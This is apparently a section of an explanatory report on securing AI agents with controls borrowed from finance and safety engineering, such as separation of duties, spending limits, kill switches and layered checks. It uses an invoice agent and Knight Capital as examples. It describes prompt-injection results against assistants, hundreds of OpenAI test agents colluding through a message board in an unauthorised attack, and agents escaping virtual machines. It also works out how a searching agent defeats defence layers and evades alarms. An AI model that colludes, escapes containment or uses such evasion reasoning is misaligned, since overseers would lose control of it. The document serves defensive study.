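But Hardy's remedy depends on the program keeping its tickets apart. A compiler's programmer can specify in fixed code which ticket goes with which file, whereas a language model chooses after reading everything in its context. If it holds tickets for 20 invoices, a hostile sentence in one email can affect how it uses all of them. The invoice company avoids this by starting a fresh session for each invoice, with one ticket. An assistant that needs someone's mail, calendar and documents at the same time can't separate them so easily, so capabilities will protect it less.

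### Separation of duties and compulsory leave

Companies also use separation of duties to protect themselves from their own staff. In a typical accounts department, one person adds suppliers, another approves orders and a third makes payments. A clerk who invents a supplier can't pay it without help, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest mistake. A two-person rule is stricter because it requires two people to agree to the same action.

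One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is to use locks that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open them. They credit Roger Needham with pointing out the idea's relevance to computers in 1973. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons.

Many banks also make staff in sensitive jobs take an unbroken holiday, often of two weeks, while a colleague does their work. This can expose some frauds that need constant attention. For example, a clerk who has diverted a supplier's payment has to intercept the supplier's reminders, and during the holiday the colleague will open them.

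The separation of permissions carries over well because it doesn't depend on the character of whoever holds them. The invoice agent can pay suppliers but can't add them, whatever it has read. The company can also apply the equivalent of compulsory leave by having a clerk or a different model process one day's invoices each month. The agent can process the same invoices in a test copy so that the company can compare the answers. Restarting the agent is not a substitute, because the replacement is the same model with the same tendencies.

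Staff controls work partly because people are afraid of getting caught. Suppose a clerk who steals €10,000 has a 20% chance of being caught, and dismissal and prosecution would be as bad for the clerk as losing €200,000. The expected penalty is €40,000, four times the gain. An agent has no salary or freedom to lose, so a company shouldn't count on punishment to restrain it. Auditing the agent's work is still worthwhile, mainly because it finds losses early. A developer can train a later model to behave better, but that doesn't deter the current agent.

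An agent has some advantages over a person, since it doesn't have gambling debts or a grudge against its manager. The people around it can still lose their jobs, so it makes sense to hold a named manager responsible for its limits.

Fear also discourages employees from plotting together, because either one might report the other. But about 700 of OpenAI's test agents joined an unauthorised attack in July 2026 after finding a shared message board. A company that divides a job between two agents should therefore let them exchange only the data the job requires.

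### When two reviewers miss the same thing

A second reviewer is most valuable when the two make different mistakes. The chance that both miss an error is

chance the first misses it × chance the second misses it, given that the first did

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. But if the second reviewer misses half of the errors the first one missed, 5% get past both, so adding the second reviewer only halves the share of errors missed.

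In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer missed about 116. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers should have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused six. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, so adding a person helped less than the separate success rates would suggest.

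Pirch and colleagues give some indirect evidence on whether using different models adds protection. They ran simulated attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and IronClaw, a more security-focused alternative, then changed the model inside each. On IronClaw, seven of the 12 applicable attacks worked with Qwen 3.5 and two Gemini models, although one needed rewording, and six of the same seven worked with GPT-5.5. A company that used two of these models in the same harness would have gained almost no extra protection against these attacks.

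The shared weakness was mostly in the software around the models. The models differed much more on OpenClaw, where all 16 attacks succeeded against Qwen but only five against GPT-5.5. Three attacks worked against all four models, while about two would be expected to if the failures were unrelated. That difference is too small to show that the models themselves share weaknesses.

Reviewers can also fail together because they lack the same fact, such as the limits of the agent's job. Two models that read the same log may then both approve a bad action, even if different companies made them.

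These results don't show how often two models make the same mistake on an invoice, but the company can measure it. It can plant 100 errors in old invoices and have both models check them. If each misses 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, about four errors should get past both. If 12 do, the second model adds much less protection than its own miss rate suggests.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

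Stock trading is a more direct precedent, because brokers already let software spend large sums without a person approving each order. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, explains how one broker lost over $460 million in a morning.

Knight's software took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped that function once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the old function.

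In late July 2012, a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, so the setting now had a different effect on the missed server than on the other seven.

On 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function too.

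In 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

| What Knight had | What it lacked | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A technician who installed the code | A second person to check every server | Someone else compares the running harness with the approved version |
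| Checks on orders entering the router | A comparison with the orders leaving it | Software compares the day's payments with the day's invoices |
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the stray trades | A link from the limit to an automatic stop | The harness and the bank refuse payments above the cap |
| A screen that showed the growing positions | Automatic alerts, and the limits themselves on the screen | An alert states the limit and the current total |
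| Staff who could investigate | Instructions on when to disconnect the system | A clerk stops the agent first and looks for the cause afterwards |

An automatic stop would have kept Knight's unwanted positions far smaller. By the end, they totaled about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. They grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit would have stopped trading within about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so Knight might have needed a higher limit. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped trading in less than a minute and a half.

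Knight had received a warning the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after an exercise. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send bad orders too. The SEC criticised Knight because it tended to prevent only the exact problem that had just occurred. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it repaired its package service without dealing with the agents' message board.

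### Limits that depend on counting

The SEC's rule requires brokers to block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed the firm's financial limits, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. These checks suit the invoice agent, and the company already has similar limits on payments.

The total of all orders matters as much as each individual order. Knight had a rule that kept each order's price within 9.5% of the market price. The rule didn't cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it couldn't have blocked erroneous orders at ordinary prices anyway. Most of Knight's trades would have looked reasonable separately, but there were far too many of them.

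These spending limits work because software can add up the value of orders without understanding them. The same method fails when harm depends on meaning. If the company limits its agent to 50 supplier emails a day, a single email within that limit could still accept a bad contract or reveal one stationer's prices to another.

The company can count attachments, new recipients and the supplier records the agent has read, since these sometimes accompany such harm. An agent that reads 300 records to answer one question is probably doing something wrong. But these counts can miss a confidential price in a short email to a regular contact. For work like this, the company has to either restrict what the agent may say, for example by having it choose from approved messages, or have someone review the text before it goes out.

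A kill switch can only prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. Stopping a payment agent after three bad payments limits the loss to those three, but if the harm comes from a single email, stopping the agent after it sends the email doesn't reduce the harm.

### Watchdogs and layers against a searching agent

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical equipment often use a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down unless the software regularly resets it. If the software hangs, the counter reaches zero and restarts the machine or puts it in a safe state. A lease applies the same idea to permissions, which expire unless they are renewed. OpenAI's Control Room applies it to monitoring, so research models are stopped if Control Room itself fails.

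A watchdog detects a failure only when software stops responding. Knight's router would have passed a watchdog's checks all morning because it was running at full speed. A confused agent is just as likely to stay busy, so the invoice company should renew the agent's lease only if the harness has recorded progress.

Safety engineers also use several layers of protection, expecting that an accident will rarely get through all of them. This works well when faults are random. Suppose there are three layers, and one in 20 points in each layer is weak. An accident that hits one random point in each layer will get through all three once in 8,000 times (20 × 20 × 20).

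Suppose a system has three layers of defence, each with 20 points, one of which is open. A fault that strikes one point in each layer at random has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting through all three. An agent that searches for a way through can try the points one at a time. If it keeps its progress after getting past a layer, it needs at most 60 attempts (20 + 20 + 20), and about 32 on average. Each extra layer of this kind makes a random breach 20 times less likely but adds at most 20 attempts to the agent's search.

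Alarms restore much of the protection. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of triggering an alarm, about 8% of searches get through all three layers unnoticed. If the chance is 50%, about 0.1% do. This assumes that an alarm stops the agent immediately, which OpenAI's alarm of June 2026 did not do. Resetting the agent also helps, provided the reset erases the agent's progress.

OpenAI's security lessons from July follow similar reasoning. OpenAI warns that groups of agents can find gaps and misconfigurations with a machine's speed and thoroughness, and may attack the protective systems themselves. It adds that gaps keep appearing, sometimes through several unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It therefore wants organisations to have their own agents attack their defences continuously.

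Safety arguments are also weaker for agents because agents search for ways to complete their tasks. An engineer can measure how often pumps fail by running a thousand of them, because a pump doesn't look for the conditions in which it will break. An agent's record on solvable tasks may be a poor guide to what it will try when a task is impossible.

But most of an office agent's mistakes are closer to ordinary faults. An agent that misreads a smudged invoice isn't searching for a way past the checks, and the next check will probably catch the error. OpenAI describes the July attack as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The invoice company can keep its layers of checks for everyday mistakes, and make such a search less likely by letting the agent give up on tasks it can't complete.

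### How much of the old practice still works

Anthropic's engineers are optimistic about established security tools. They argue that agents may be a new kind of software, but they still read files, open network connections and start programs, which older tools can already restrict. In Anthropic's products, those tools worked while the company's own additions failed. This is good evidence about the attacks those products have faced so far, but weaker evidence about future models, since OpenAI's strongest agents found ways out of small virtual machines when told to look for them.

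Anthropic doesn't treat containment as sufficient for every model. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because the model could do too much damage. It expects similarly capable models to become suitable for broader release once defenders have strengthened critical systems and safeguards have improved.

OpenAI still regards least privilege, isolation and strong authentication as vital, but says nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Its own failures in 2026 support both points, since they involved a widely shared login and a network barrier that agents could bypass. But this advice doesn't specify how many layers of control a small company needs, or how to check whether they are independent.

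Pirch and colleagues argue for treating agents like operating systems. They tried up to 16 kinds of attack on four open-source assistants. OpenClaw, the most popular, was vulnerable to all 16, and even IronClaw was vulnerable to seven. None of the four reliably kept one user's private data from other users, and none stopped the agent from sending unauthorised messages. Thorough sandboxing blocked the attacks it was meant to block, but small omissions were enough to make it ineffective.

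The paper concludes that developers could make agents much safer by combining protections already found in different products. The tests support this, because most failures came from missing or incomplete protections. But the tests used default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so they don't show how often a carefully configured agent would fail.

The comparison with operating systems is less helpful for judging the agent's work. An operating system isn't expected to check whether a user's spreadsheet is correct. The invoice company, however, needs to know whether it owed the money, and no permission system can determine that.

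A more pessimistic view is that containment will weaken as models improve, because an agent needs to find only one gap that the builder has missed, and a more capable agent searches faster. Raftari comes close to this view, arguing that tools which look safe separately can combine into a way out. In July the combination included a command line, a shared login, a package service and a great deal of time to think. Raftari also points out that an agent that can reach a system, or find a password for it, doesn't necessarily have permission to use either.

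OpenAI's October test supports the pessimists, since its agents found flaws in nearly every remaining service with some connection to the internet. But OpenAI learned what to fix from those flaws, and the patches also help other users of the same software. Defenders can also remove a connection, which leaves nothing there for a better model to exploit. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from stronger models. A fair test would put successive models in the same environment, with the same time and tools, and count how many get out.

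Containment will probably weaken fastest where agents have many connections and a long time to explore them, as they did in OpenAI's research environment. The invoice agent has only a few narrow connections and ten minutes for each invoice, but a better model could still find a flaw in the harness that earlier models missed.
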